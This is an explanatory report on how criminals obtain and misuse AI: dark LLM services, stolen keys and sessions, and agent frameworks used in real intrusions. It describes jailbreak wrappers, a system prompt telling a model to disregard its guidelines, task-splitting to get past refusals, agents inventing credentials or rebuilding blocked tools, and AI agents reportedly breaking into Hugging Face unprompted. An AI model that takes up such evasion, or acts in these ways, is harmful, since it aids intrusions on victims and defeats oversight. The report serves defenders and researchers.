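PromptLock, a ransomware program (one that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment), is the best-known example of malware designed around a model that no AI company hosts. Researchers at New York University built it as a prototype, and Google lists it as experimental, although it caused some alarm in 2025 before its origin was known. PromptLock sends its requests to an open-weight model running on Ollama, so no company can cut off its access by canceling a key. The attacker must either run the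 model on their own server, in which case defenders can block the connection to it, or get the model onto the victim's computer first.

Some attackers use AI tools already installed on the victim's computer. QUIETVAULT, malware that Google observed in real operations, steals programmers' login credentials and then uses these tools to search for more. If the tools rely on a hosted model, an AI company may still receive the requests, but they will appear to come from the victim.

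The cloud offers attackers more powerful hardware. According to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026), Google reported in September 2026 that it suspected UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of running AI models inside cloud environments the group had already broken into. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organizations in North America. Gizmodo adds that the model was open source, and that running it this way gave the group free computing power without the trail a commercial AI service would leave.

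This avoids both the memory problem and the risk of a cancelled key. The model's developer sees nothing, but the victim and its cloud provider could notice an unfamiliar program, heavy use of graphics chips, or an unexpectedly large bill.

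## What do dark LLM services sell, and what runs behind them?

Someone who lacks the hardware to run a large model, or the skill to alter a small one, can pay for access instead. Sellers of dark LLM services offer a chat window or an API key, usually by monthly subscription and for cryptocurrency, and promise a model that will not refuse requests. Their advertisements do not reliably identify the underlying model, so researchers have investigated by buying subscriptions, reading the sellers' code, watching network traffic and questioning the chatbots.

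### WormGPT and the copies that took its name

*An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro, dates the launch of WormGPT to March 2023. By July the seller was advertising it on criminal forums for a little over €100 a month, as a tool for producing malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. In August, after press coverage, the creator announced that the project was closing. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, attributes the closure to attention from journalists and law enforcement.

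Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots using the WormGPT name, and they think it very unlikely that any of them descends from the original. The operators of one were seeking investors and said that 147 people had already put in more than $3 million. The researchers want to check this claim before believing it. The Record reported that Cato Networks, a network security company, studied newer versions in 2025 and concluded that their makers had adapted existing models. Rapid7 says that recent versions, such as one sold as WormGPT v4, share no code with the original and are often wrappers around models such as Grok or Mixtral.

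The WormGPT name still attracts customers. Earlier in 2026, intruders broke into a service called WormGPT and exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 users, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). Because so many services use the name, that figure doesn't show how large the original was, and it may include people who signed up without paying.

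### The first systematic study

Most of what researchers know about the early market comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), short for "malicious LLM applications". The team, at Indiana University Bloomington, collected 13,353 listings that sellers posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 listings, from 11 sellers, advertised a dark LLM service. They covered 14 services, most of which appeared in July and August 2023.

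The team also found 198 free chatbots that users had set up to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They were on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people can customize a commercial model and share the result. On FlowGPT, people had used the average malicious chatbot about 10,600 times, compared with about 3,800 times for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. The researchers reported the chatbots to both sites in late 2023, but 150 were still available in March 2024.

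All 212 services and chatbots seemed to run on a few models. The researchers identified eight: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, and two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free chatbots.

The paid services took more work to trace to a model. The researchers obtained nine of them, seven by paying. Two were jailbreak prompts that the buyer could use with someone else's model. The researchers identified the model behind four others from the code, network traffic or hosting page. The last three ran on servers that hid the model, so the researchers trained a classifier on about 15,000 answers from six candidate models to identify which one had written the services' answers. In testing, the classifier's precision and recall were both 87%. Of these seven services, six used OpenAI's models and one used an open-weight model.

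Three of the services depended on older OpenAI models that the researchers class as uncensored, so the sellers didn't need a jailbreak. All three stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. By March, only four of the nine services were still running, though nearly all the advertisements were still up.

The services varied in quality. The researchers gave each one 31 malicious prompts, three times each. Among answers to requests for code, the share containing a program that would compile (pass the checks needed before a computer can run it) ranged from 5% to 67% across services. Antivirus scanners missed most of these programs. Two security professionals then examined 30 samples that had compiled and evaded the scanners, half of them from the free chatbots, and found that 26 were malicious.

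The services did worse at breaking into a particular target. The team asked for exploits for two known flaws in an open-source program, set up a copy of the program, and ran everything that compiled. None of the 22 exploits worked, and eight only printed a description of the flaw. A few of the services' other exploits worked against software deliberately left vulnerable for teaching.

Their phishing emails were also easier to spot than those written by people. In a survey, 83 participants correctly identified 78% of the services' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of older ones that criminals had written without an LLM. The participants were generally suspicious, and also mistook nearly two in five legitimate emails for phishing. The services' emails relied heavily on urgent requests for account details, which many people have learned to distrust.

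These scores are for models from 2023, and a wrapper built today could pass requests to a far stronger model. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had used the services' output. None of the malicious code they generated with the services had already appeared in a large antivirus database, and none of 36,343 real phishing pages closely resembled the pages the services produced. This is weak evidence of low use, because a model rarely writes the same thing twice.

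The study's best-known figure is WormGPT's income of $28,325, which the researchers calculated from 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to the service between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Some of this money arrived after the announced closure. The researchers also paid for WormGPT themselves and received nothing. The income is therefore good evidence of what people would pay for an AI model without restrictions, but not of what they received.

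### Why sellers wrap other companies' models

Google, Trend Micro and Rapid7 have since reached much the same conclusion about the services of 2025 and 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones such as Gemini. Trend Micro's Ciancaglini and Sancho saw no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure at the end of 2025. Rapid7 wrote in June that most services depend on jailbreaks, wrappers or fine-tuned open-weight models. All three companies sell security products, but commercial interest is unlikely to explain this finding because it makes the sellers of dark LLM services look less formidable.

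A wrapper is simple to operate because the seller needs only an account with the AI company, a working jailbreak and a payment page. The seller's server adds hidden text to each request, typically the jailbreak and some instructions about tone, then forwards the request to the company. If the company blocks the jailbreak, the service stops being "uncensored" until the seller finds another.

Training a competitive model from scratch takes computing power, data and expertise that few criminals have. Ciancaglini and Sancho argue that it makes more sense for criminals to exploit the billions of dollars that AI companies have already spent.

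A dark LLM service needs to add little to existing models. KawaiiGPT, which several security companies noticed in November 2025, is free and passes requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. Rapid7 found little sign of technical sophistication in it and thinks it matters mainly because a free tool can introduce beginners to AI-assisted fraud. Another brand, DevilGPT, mostly collects other AI tools in one place and has no unlocked model of its own.

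Some sellers have moved from chatbots to more complete products. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes platforms with a built-in model and jailbreak, so the buyer doesn't have to choose either. Maor (2026), of Cato Networks, followed a Russian-speaking seller who began in March by sharing advice about misusing commercial models and by June was marketing an attack platform based on them.

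### Xanthorox and its "own" servers

Xanthorox is the best-documented case of a seller falsely claiming that a service was independent of the major AI companies. Its developer announced it in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. The developer said Xanthorox ran custom-built models on dedicated servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which would have meant that no AI company could see customers' requests. Access cost $300 a month.

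Despite Xanthorox's reputation, its developer published documentation and video tutorials, described the service as a tool for ethical hacking and research, and banned illicit use in its terms.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It wrote clear, effective malicious code, with comments and instructions for adapting it, but was much less useful for other criminal tasks. It could not access the internet or the dark web, had no stolen data to offer, and did not recognize fairly recent software flaws.

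The researchers then asked the chatbot for its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation, and it provided them. Part of the prompt created a flirtatious female character, and much of the rest instructed the model to disregard its guidelines and moral constraints. The chatbot's answers about its fine-tuning suggested that this, too, had mainly served to remove refusals and establish the character.

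The jailbreak was odd because the developer claimed to have built the model. A developer who trains a model can leave out the refusals, and anyone else can download an uncensored model for free. A jailbreak makes more sense if the model belongs to someone else who wants it to refuse. The researchers asked the chatbot several times what it was, and it said it was Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's servers.

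A chatbot can be wrong about its own identity, so this was not proof. But the researchers sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing Google's models in violation of its policies. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group added that several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini, powered the service, and that Google had disabled every account and project it could link to Xanthorox. Rapid7 still listed Xanthorox among the market's main services in June.

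Customers who paid for privacy had in fact been sending at least some of their requests to Google, although Google could not identify them individually. The operator's reliance on Google may also explain why the product was so limited. Sancho and colleagues point out that an operator who relies on a large AI company has to be careful about what customers do, because browsing criminal sites or sending very detailed attack instructions could reveal the service to that company.

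### Open models give sellers another option

When Sancho and colleagues tested Xanthorox, they thought criminals kept using jailbroken commercial models because models run on private hardware were less capable. That reason weakened during 2026, as the gap between open-weight and closed models on hacking tests narrowed to months.

The security company Sophos may have found a service that took this route. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, which a seller began advertising in August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion weights. Sophos could not verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that the model was from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. When the researchers asked the cheapest tier for a simple remote access trojan (malware that lets an attacker control someone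 else's computer), it wrote one and explained how it worked, but they did not run the code.

If Sophos is right about Qwen, the seller's claim to have a proprietary model is false, as Xanthorox's was. But Alibaba, Qwen's developer, can't close an account or block a jailbreak on a server it doesn't control. Sophos therefore expects such a service to be more stable than a wrapper, although a cloud company could still shut down a rented server.

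Posts on criminal forums also support this. The cyber risk monitoring company Bitsight tracked thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Pogorelec reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and that some forum members described removing refusals themselves. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT fell by 8.7%. But jailbreaking remained the most popular AI topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters.

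Counts of forum posts are a rough measure. Mentions of phishing fell by almost as much as mentions of the chatbots, which doesn't mean criminals are giving up phishing. The rise in interest in open models is more informative, though it may not help the sellers of dark LLM services. Someone who can rent a server and run GLM has little reason to pay for a chatbot like Luciferus, so the branded services may increasingly be left with customers who can't run a model themselves.

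### Prices, fraud and rebranding

Most subscriptions in these studies cost about $20 to $300 a month. Some services are free, and Rapid7 reports that the most elaborate arrangements cost thousands of dollars. Prices change often, and even a single product can have conflicting prices. For example, Luciferus's website and forum advertisement gave different names and prices for its tiers, and Sophos could not explain why.

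Lin, Liao and colleagues found no clear relationship between the price and quality of dark LLM services in 2023, and one of the more expensive services did badly at all three tasks they tested. The services were cheap compared with ordinary malware. The most expensive cost $199 a month, about half the price of a computer worm on sale in the same underground market.

Nobody has measured how much of the market is fraudulent, but the 2023 study gives some idea. Three of the 14 services took the researchers' money and never provided access. Forum users had accused two of those three, and two others, of being scams, so five of the 14 either failed to provide access or had been called scams. The sample is small, and some sellers may have suspected that they were dealing with researchers. One seller became alarmed by questions about what the service could do and refused to sell.

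Rapid7 regards names such as DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and WolfGPT, all of which appeared in the 2023 study, mainly as disposable labels that sellers put on public models. It calls many such services "scam-of-the-month" offers but accepts that some do provide an unrestricted model. A seller can use a new name to escape a takedown or to win back buyers after a service fails. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho instead saw the market settling around a few established sellers, with fewer new brands than before. A few lasting services could exist alongside a larger number of short-lived ones, but the two companies clearly disagree about how mature the market is.

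A real service's appeal can also come from marketing. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, based on forum posts from early 2026, found sellers adding "AI" to the descriptions of familiar attack tools. One seller said an update to a long-established tool improved its interface, made it easier to automate and let it connect to Claude. Sophos did not check whether the products worked as advertised. Many forum members were doubtful, and some worried that AI would take work away from professional malware writers.

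### Companies that sell uncensored models openly

Venice.ai and Abliteration.ai are legal businesses that openly offer access to uncensored models. Sellers and their supporters cite security work as one use for these models. Professional testers need exploits and convincing phishing emails, so a model that refuses to write them is of limited use, even if refusing might be right in other cases. Customers who write fiction or dislike a chatbot's moralizing may also want an uncensored model.

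FreedomGPT shows how hard it can be to distinguish this business from the criminal one. It had a public website and told customers that its model answered questions honestly and without judging them. It ran on an uncensored version of Llama 2. Lin, Liao and colleagues counted it among their 14 criminal services because someone had also advertised it on a hacking forum and it would write malicious code.

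A ban on illegal use in the terms of service does not distinguish a legitimate company from a dark LLM service, since Xanthorox had one too. A better test is whether the company can detect and stop abuse. A company that hosts an uncensored model can still keep records, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts, even though the model no longer refuses requests. It gives up much of its ability to enforce its own rules if it promises customers that it will store nothing, as Xanthorox did in its terms.

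Lin, Liao and colleagues would go further and reserve uncensored models mainly for vetted organizations or specific research. Because the weights are already free to download, vetting by one company would not keep them from anyone with suitable hardware. It could still matter for the largest models, because few people can run a model with trillions of weights themselves, and a company that hosts an uncensored version for a small monthly fee gives many more people access to it.

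### Stolen accounts, keys and servers

Criminals also use ordinary AI products under other people's names or at their expense. Rapid7 says that stolen access and free tools are often the default at the cheap end of the market. Hijacking someone else's model access is called LLMjacking, and Microsoft has gone to court over one such operation.

API keys are an obvious target because software often stores them as plain text. Check Point Research reported in spring 2026 that attackers were collecting keys for several AI companies on a large scale from the configuration files of hacked systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers can also take keys from carelessly set up open-source programs that people use to manage access to several models. Sellers offer the keys on forums, sometimes through brokers.

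A thief may be able to enter an account without a key or password by using a stolen session token, the data a browser stores to keep someone logged in to a website. Malware called an infostealer can copy the token, and someone who loads the copy into another browser may avoid both the password prompt and the usual second check. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one collection of stolen data that a criminal gave away on Telegram in August 2026 as a free sample. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta, which sells login security, found 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services on 404 of the computers, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found 24 working API keys for AI services.

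The collection contained far more tokens for Google and Microsoft, but those companies use one login for email, documents and AI, so most of their tokens probably had little to do with AI. The Anthropic figure is easier to interpret. In this single sample, which its owner gave away, about 7% of the infected computers held a token for Anthropic's services.

Other resellers create accounts instead of stealing them. Many AI and cloud companies offer new customers a free trial or credits. With automated sign-ups, one person can claim the offer hundreds of times, pool the accounts and sell access to the pool. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that this had become an industry with its own software for registering accounts, passing phone verification and spreading requests across accounts. Google saw a suspected Chinese espionage group try to use a program that registered premium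 accounts and immediately cancelled them. Another China-linked group used software that combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into one pool.

Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examined resellers that advertised access to leading models for 70% to 90% less than the official price. One reseller explained on its website that it used up the credits attached to new cloud accounts and charged customers for the access. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. At an AI video company that offered free trials, Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses.

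Most of these customers may not be hackers. Okta notes that people in China often cannot get direct access to the leading American models, and that Chinese-language resellers seem to operate on a much larger scale than English-speaking criminals. Other customers want a discount and may not realize that the reseller is breaking the AI company's rules. This ordinary demand helps hackers because it keeps the resellers in business and makes hackers harder to spot among the other customers.

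Buyers take risks too. The reseller can read every prompt and sell it to someone else, or charge for a leading model while supplying a cheaper one. Okta also contacted a seller who offered trial accounts for $40 and falsely claimed they would turn into paid memberships when the trial ended. A criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers.

Finally, attackers can take over models that businesses and hobbyists run on their own machines. SentinelLABS found 175,108 exposed hosts, and attackers look for them constantly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that a researcher set up to look like a private AI server. An internet scanning service listed it within three hours, and probes of what it could do began an hour later. The decoy received more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23% of them aimed at finding or exploiting AI models and agents.

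Some of the people behind such requests are looking for access to resell. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes an organized group that broke into exposed AI servers and resold access to them. Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys in 40 days, although these came from several groups.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, attackers mistook Symantec's decoy server for an unprotected model and sent it the complete instructions for an AI agent. The agent was supposed to find new targets, break in, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The hijacked model would do the planning. The instructions show what the attackers intended, but not what they achieved elsewhere.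 Most of the decoy's other traffic, more than 127,000 requests in total, consisted of probes and attempts to use stolen keys.

### Who pays, and why the abuse is hard to detect

Every answer from a model costs money in electricity, hardware or fees. Attackers who use stolen access make someone else pay for it.

| Source of access | Who bears most of the cost | Who is in a position to notice |
|---|---|---|
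| Stolen API key | The key's owner | The owner, from the bill; the AI company, from the requests |
| Stolen session | The account holder | The account holder and the AI company |
| Bulk-registered trial accounts | The company that gave the free credits | That company, at sign-up or from patterns across accounts |
| Hijacked private server | The server's owner | The owner, and the hosting company if there is one |

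Stolen AI access can cost victims large sums. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions a software architect who received an unexpected bill for $25,000 and an organization that lost nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. In a third case Okta reports, a stolen key cost an AI testing company $600,000 in credits. The thief can also read any source code, contracts, customer data and old conversations in the account.

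Pogorelec reports that Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale that came without a model. Buyers supply stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, set a spending limit and choose their targets, and the keys' owners pay for the scans. The seller claimed that the tool had found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 computers, which Bitsight could not verify. A stolen key leaves the model's refusals in place, so the buyer would still need a jailbreak, or tasks that the model accepts as legitimate security testing. Pogorelec, however, writes that the arrangement sidesteps the AI companies' safety training.

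Misuse of a stolen account is hard to detect partly because the account is genuine. A stolen key may belong to a software company that sends thousands of technical requests a day, and a few hundred more about network security may not stand out. A thief with a stolen session can also route the connection through another address so the login does not appear to come from an unlikely country.

Resellers' software can spread one attacker's requests over many accounts and mix them with requests from hundreds of other customers, so each account shows a jumble of unrelated fragments. When an AI company bans one account, the software switches to another. Kirk adds that stolen access makes attacks harder to trace.

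Google suggests that AI companies examine the network infrastructure that account-pooling services use, which can reveal that seemingly separate accounts are connected. Owners of API keys can limit the damage from a stolen key by capping each key's spending or by accepting requests only from their own internet addresses.

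## What changes when a model runs attack tools as an agent?

Someone who buys a stolen key or a subscription to a criminal chatbot still has to run the code the model writes, read the error message and ask again. An agent does this work itself. The attackers who mistook Symantec's decoy server for an unprotected model wanted it to continue for up to 100,000 steps.

### How the loop works

An agent framework starts by sending the model a goal and a list of tools it may use. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The framework runs the tool and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This continues until the model reports that it has reached the goal or the run hits a limit on time, money or steps.

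Suppose someone asks an agent to find last year's tax return on a computer. It searches for files with "tax" in the name and finds nothing. It then lists the folders, sees that their names are in French, and searches for "impôts" instead. An ordinary script would have stopped after the first search unless its programmer had foreseen the problem. Manning's *Threat-modeling agentic pipelines*, a textbook chapter for security testers, similarly distinguishes traditional tools, which repeat fixed steps, from AI that can interpret context and adapt its strategy.

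Agents can also correct their own errors during attacks. In the extortion operation that Sysdig described in July 2026, the agent failed to create an administrator account on a server. It identified the likely cause, rewrote its code and succeeded 31 seconds later, according to CX Today's *First Fully Autonomous AI Ransomware Campaign Raises the Stakes for Enterprise Cybersecurity*.

A framework helps an ordinary model achieve more by letting it check its guesses against real results, leave specialized work to programs that experts have improved for years, and retry steps that fail. Retries matter a great deal in a long task. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will finish about 1% of its attacks (0.8²⁰). With three tries at each step, its chance of getting a step right rises to 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and it will finish about 85% of its attacks (0.992²⁰).

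Real attacks are harder than this calculation implies. An agent may repeat the same mistake, or not notice that it made one. Even in the example, it would fail about five times along the way, and each failure could alert a defender.

### Memory and teams of agents

A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the framework has to include a record of what has happened in each request. In a long operation, this record can exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. Many frameworks therefore store findings in files or a database and give the model only those it needs for the current step. Without this memory, an agent might scan the same computer twice or lose track of a password it found hours earlier.

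Frameworks can also divide the work among several agents. ThreatCluster's *Agentic Red-Team Tools Flaws Let Hackers Steal API Keys, Escape Sandboxes* summarizes a study of 12 widely used security frameworks. In these frameworks, an orchestrator typically manages the loop, the memory and any limits on what the agents may do, while one or more workers run the tools. The agents may all be the same model with different instructions. Each has a shorter record to track, and they can work on different parts of a network at the same time.

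One agent can also check another's findings, which is useful because models sometimes report flaws that don't exist. But if the checker accepts a false finding, the other agents may waste hours on it.

### Why tools for security testers suit intruders

Many of the frameworks used in known attacks began as software for penetration testing, or authorized hacking. Manning's chapter explains that this testing produces so many scan results, logs and possible flaws that coordinating the work by hand has become increasingly difficult, which gives testers good reason to want agents.

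Testers and intruders both map a network, look for flaws, find out which ones they can exploit and see how far they can get. The main difference is that testers have permission, which depends on a contract between people. A framework can require users to confirm that they have permission, or to list the systems they may test, but it can't easily check what they enter. If the framework is open source, users can also remove the requirement.

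*RedTeamLLM* (2025), which introduced its own testing framework, rated the spread of such frameworks as high in both probability and likely impact.

Testing frameworks have some disadvantages for an intruder. Authorized testers often don't need to hide, and Google found in November 2026 that frameworks running without restrictions left conspicuous traces that made them easier to detect, at least for now. The study of 12 frameworks also found that most had design flaws that a hostile target could exploit to attack the computer running the framework.

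### Anthropic's two disclosures in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped with the break-ins, chose which data to take and analyzed the victims' finances to set ransom demands, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. A person still directed the campaign but left many tactical decisions to the model.

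Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that the company had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As Digital Forensics Magazine's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* explains, the attackers connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools and ran several intrusions in parallel. They pretended to work for a legitimate security company and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless out of context. They targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them.

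Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from exploring the victims' networks to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them.

The estimate comes from a company that could read the requests. It measures the model's share of the work, which is a poor guide to how much the human's part mattered. A person might spend only two minutes choosing a target and approving a break-in, yet those are the most important decisions. Paraben's *The First Documented Fully Autonomous AI Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* uses "fully autonomous" in its title but reports that the operation was 80 to 90% autonomous.

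Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work. In other cases, it presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Google's observations from May to September 2026

By May 2026, attackers were using ready-made testing frameworks against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected China-linked attacker who used two of them, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike's memory system kept an up-to-date map of what the agent had found about its targets, so the agent could move between scanning tools without waiting for a person. Strix used several agents to look for flaws and check whether the flaws were real.

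Google thought the combination could expand the search for flaws "with minimal human oversight", but it did not identify the model or report a successful break-in. The case is good evidence that attackers had adopted these frameworks, but much weaker evidence of what they gained.

Google also examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that contained a small agent. The malware sent Gemini a description of the screen, Gemini replied with the next tap or swipe, and the malware carried it out. Google disabled the resources behind PROMPTSPY, as it had with PROMPTFLUX, but these attackers had prepared for that by adding a way to replace the API key remotely.

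In September, Google reported that a criminal seeking money had used a team of agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The attacker first broke into an organization's cloud systems, then built the agents' framework there from a programming chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* adds that the agents fixed problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, which made it look legitimate.

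Google did not attribute the initial break-in in this operation to the agents. It wrote at the time that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

### exploit_agent

Google changed that assessment on November 16, 2026. Its researchers had found a framework, which they called exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. The framework connected several models, including leading ones and others that ran locally.

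A security fix changes the faulty part of a program, so comparing the old and new versions can reveal where the flaw was. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that exploit_agent made this comparison continuously for popular web applications. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it without human approval. The exploits could work only on systems whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

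According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Google's analysts believe the hackers' attack was the first that AI ran with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google's report, called it the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in.

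Vanderlee's description doesn't cover what happened before and after the break-in. A person had to set up the framework, and a Russian-language comment showed where to enter the API keys. Data on the server suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so a person may also have chosen the kind of target. The server held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites, but their presence doesn't prove that a model decided when to run them.

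The server also held data from victims, so the operator had evidently broken into some systems. Google did not disclose how many organizations exploit_agent had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system was "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in". His description is more cautious than Google's announcement that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived, and it fits the published evidence better.

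The other frameworks in the same report were less autonomous. Attackers used CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace industry and a customized version of PentAGI to look for flaws in organizations across Asia. Riley writes that these frameworks automated separate steps of an attack. Google still saw a general move "beyond manual prompting" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*).

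### A telecom company, a lone operator and an internet provider

Malbear Labs, a security research group, had published a more detailed record a week earlier. While searching for exposed folders on the internet, it found one containing more than 70 transcripts of an agent's work and the agent's own reports. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the agent spent over two weeks attacking a European telecom company and 13 organizations that used its data center and cloud services.

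The agent ran on the model DeepSeek Flash, with a custom framework and a jailbreak prompt about 78,000 characters long. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts. The operator wrote short messages in Chinese, such as "Go on" and "Stop". They also chose which part of the network to attack, put three computers off limits and asked about the agent's list of flaws. Between messages, the agent worked alone. It wrote a replacement when security software blocked one of its tools.

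The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco, the software's maker, had fixed in August. The transcripts showed it extracting dozens of sets of login details, and the agent reported reaching billing records and what Malbear described as millions of patient records. Malbear's post does not establish whether anyone checked these claims with the victims, how much data left the network, or whether the attacker broke into all 13 organizations. Claude had exaggerated its findings in 2025, so an agent's own report is a poor substitute for a victim's confirmation.

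Refusals were a much greater obstacle in the case that Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes. Acronis, a security and backup company, investigated a lone operator in Taiwan who built a team of 12 agents and used it against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped the operator build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit flaws. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their replies included lectures about cybercrime laws. Several models responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. The operator never tried a forged letter of permission, so Acronis doesn't know whether one would have worked.

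The operator then turned to local models with their refusals removed. These complied with requests to attack but were less effective, and the operator's hardware limited them further. They produced more information than one person could handle, much of it wrong. The agents also had instructions not to bother the operator, and they skipped a Honduran military base that they classed as out of scope. Even so, Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, in which the operator stole medical and personal data.

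Refusals offered different amounts of protection in the BOSSAI and telecom cases. In one, they forced the operator to use worse models, and in the other, a jailbreak seems to have removed them altogether. The difference may come from the models, the prompts or the operators' skill, and two cases are too few to tell which. Skill probably matters, since Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, found that attackers' sophistication varied widely depending on what they already knew.

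In December 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider, summarized in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the attacker was searching subscriber records, including names, addresses and phone numbers. The attacker also placed remote-control software on three more servers within 13 minutes. When a login or connection failed, the attacker changed something in the next attempt, and several parts of the attack ran at the same time.

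The hacked servers had communicated with a computer running CyberStrikeAI, a framework built for authorized testing. This linked the attack to the framework, but Microsoft said it could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work. Agents would likely produce fast, parallel activity, but a skilled person with good scripts can also move quickly.

ThreatBook, a security company that had acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued it in late November because of the abuse. The decision could do little to stop this attacker, who had switched to a modified version of another framework, ARTEX, within the previous month.

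### What "autonomous" means in these cases

Worms have spread without a person directing them since at least 1988, when the Morris worm moved across the early internet. But a worm can use only the methods its programmer gave it, while an agent can write a new tool when a defender blocks the old one, as the agent in the telecom attack did.

Several companies have nevertheless announced a "first". Anthropic reported the first espionage campaign run largely by AI, and Sysdig the first such extortion operation. In August 2026, Security Arsenal (2026) relayed a claim by Dream, an Israeli security company, that it had documented the first fully autonomous attack on a government. In that case, suspected China-linked attackers directed eight agents against a Taiwanese government network over four days. Google's claim came three months later. These claims cover different types and stages of attack,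 so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but they make "first autonomous attack" nearly useless as a description.

It is more informative to ask who chose the targets and how anyone knows what happened.

| Case | Source of the evidence | Who chose the targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 (Anthropic) | Requests to Claude | The operators | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets |
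| exploit_agent, 2026 (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | The attacker's exposed server | Possibly the operator, at least by country and industry | Data from victims; number of successful attacks undisclosed |
| Telecom intrusion, 2026 (Mascellino) | The attacker's exposed folder | The operator | Access to the telecom's network; claims about patient records unconfirmed |
| BOSSAI, 2026 (Acronis) | The attacker's own systems | The operator, though agents decided what was in scope | Confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services |
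| CyberStrikeAI intrusion, 2026 (The Hacker News) | The victim's servers | Not established | Access to subscriber records; three more servers compromised |

People who wanted money, information or access started these attacks and set up the systems that carried them out. The exception is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which nobody had told to attack the company. In the other cases, "autonomous" mostly means that the agents chose the steps and recovered from failures without asking for help.

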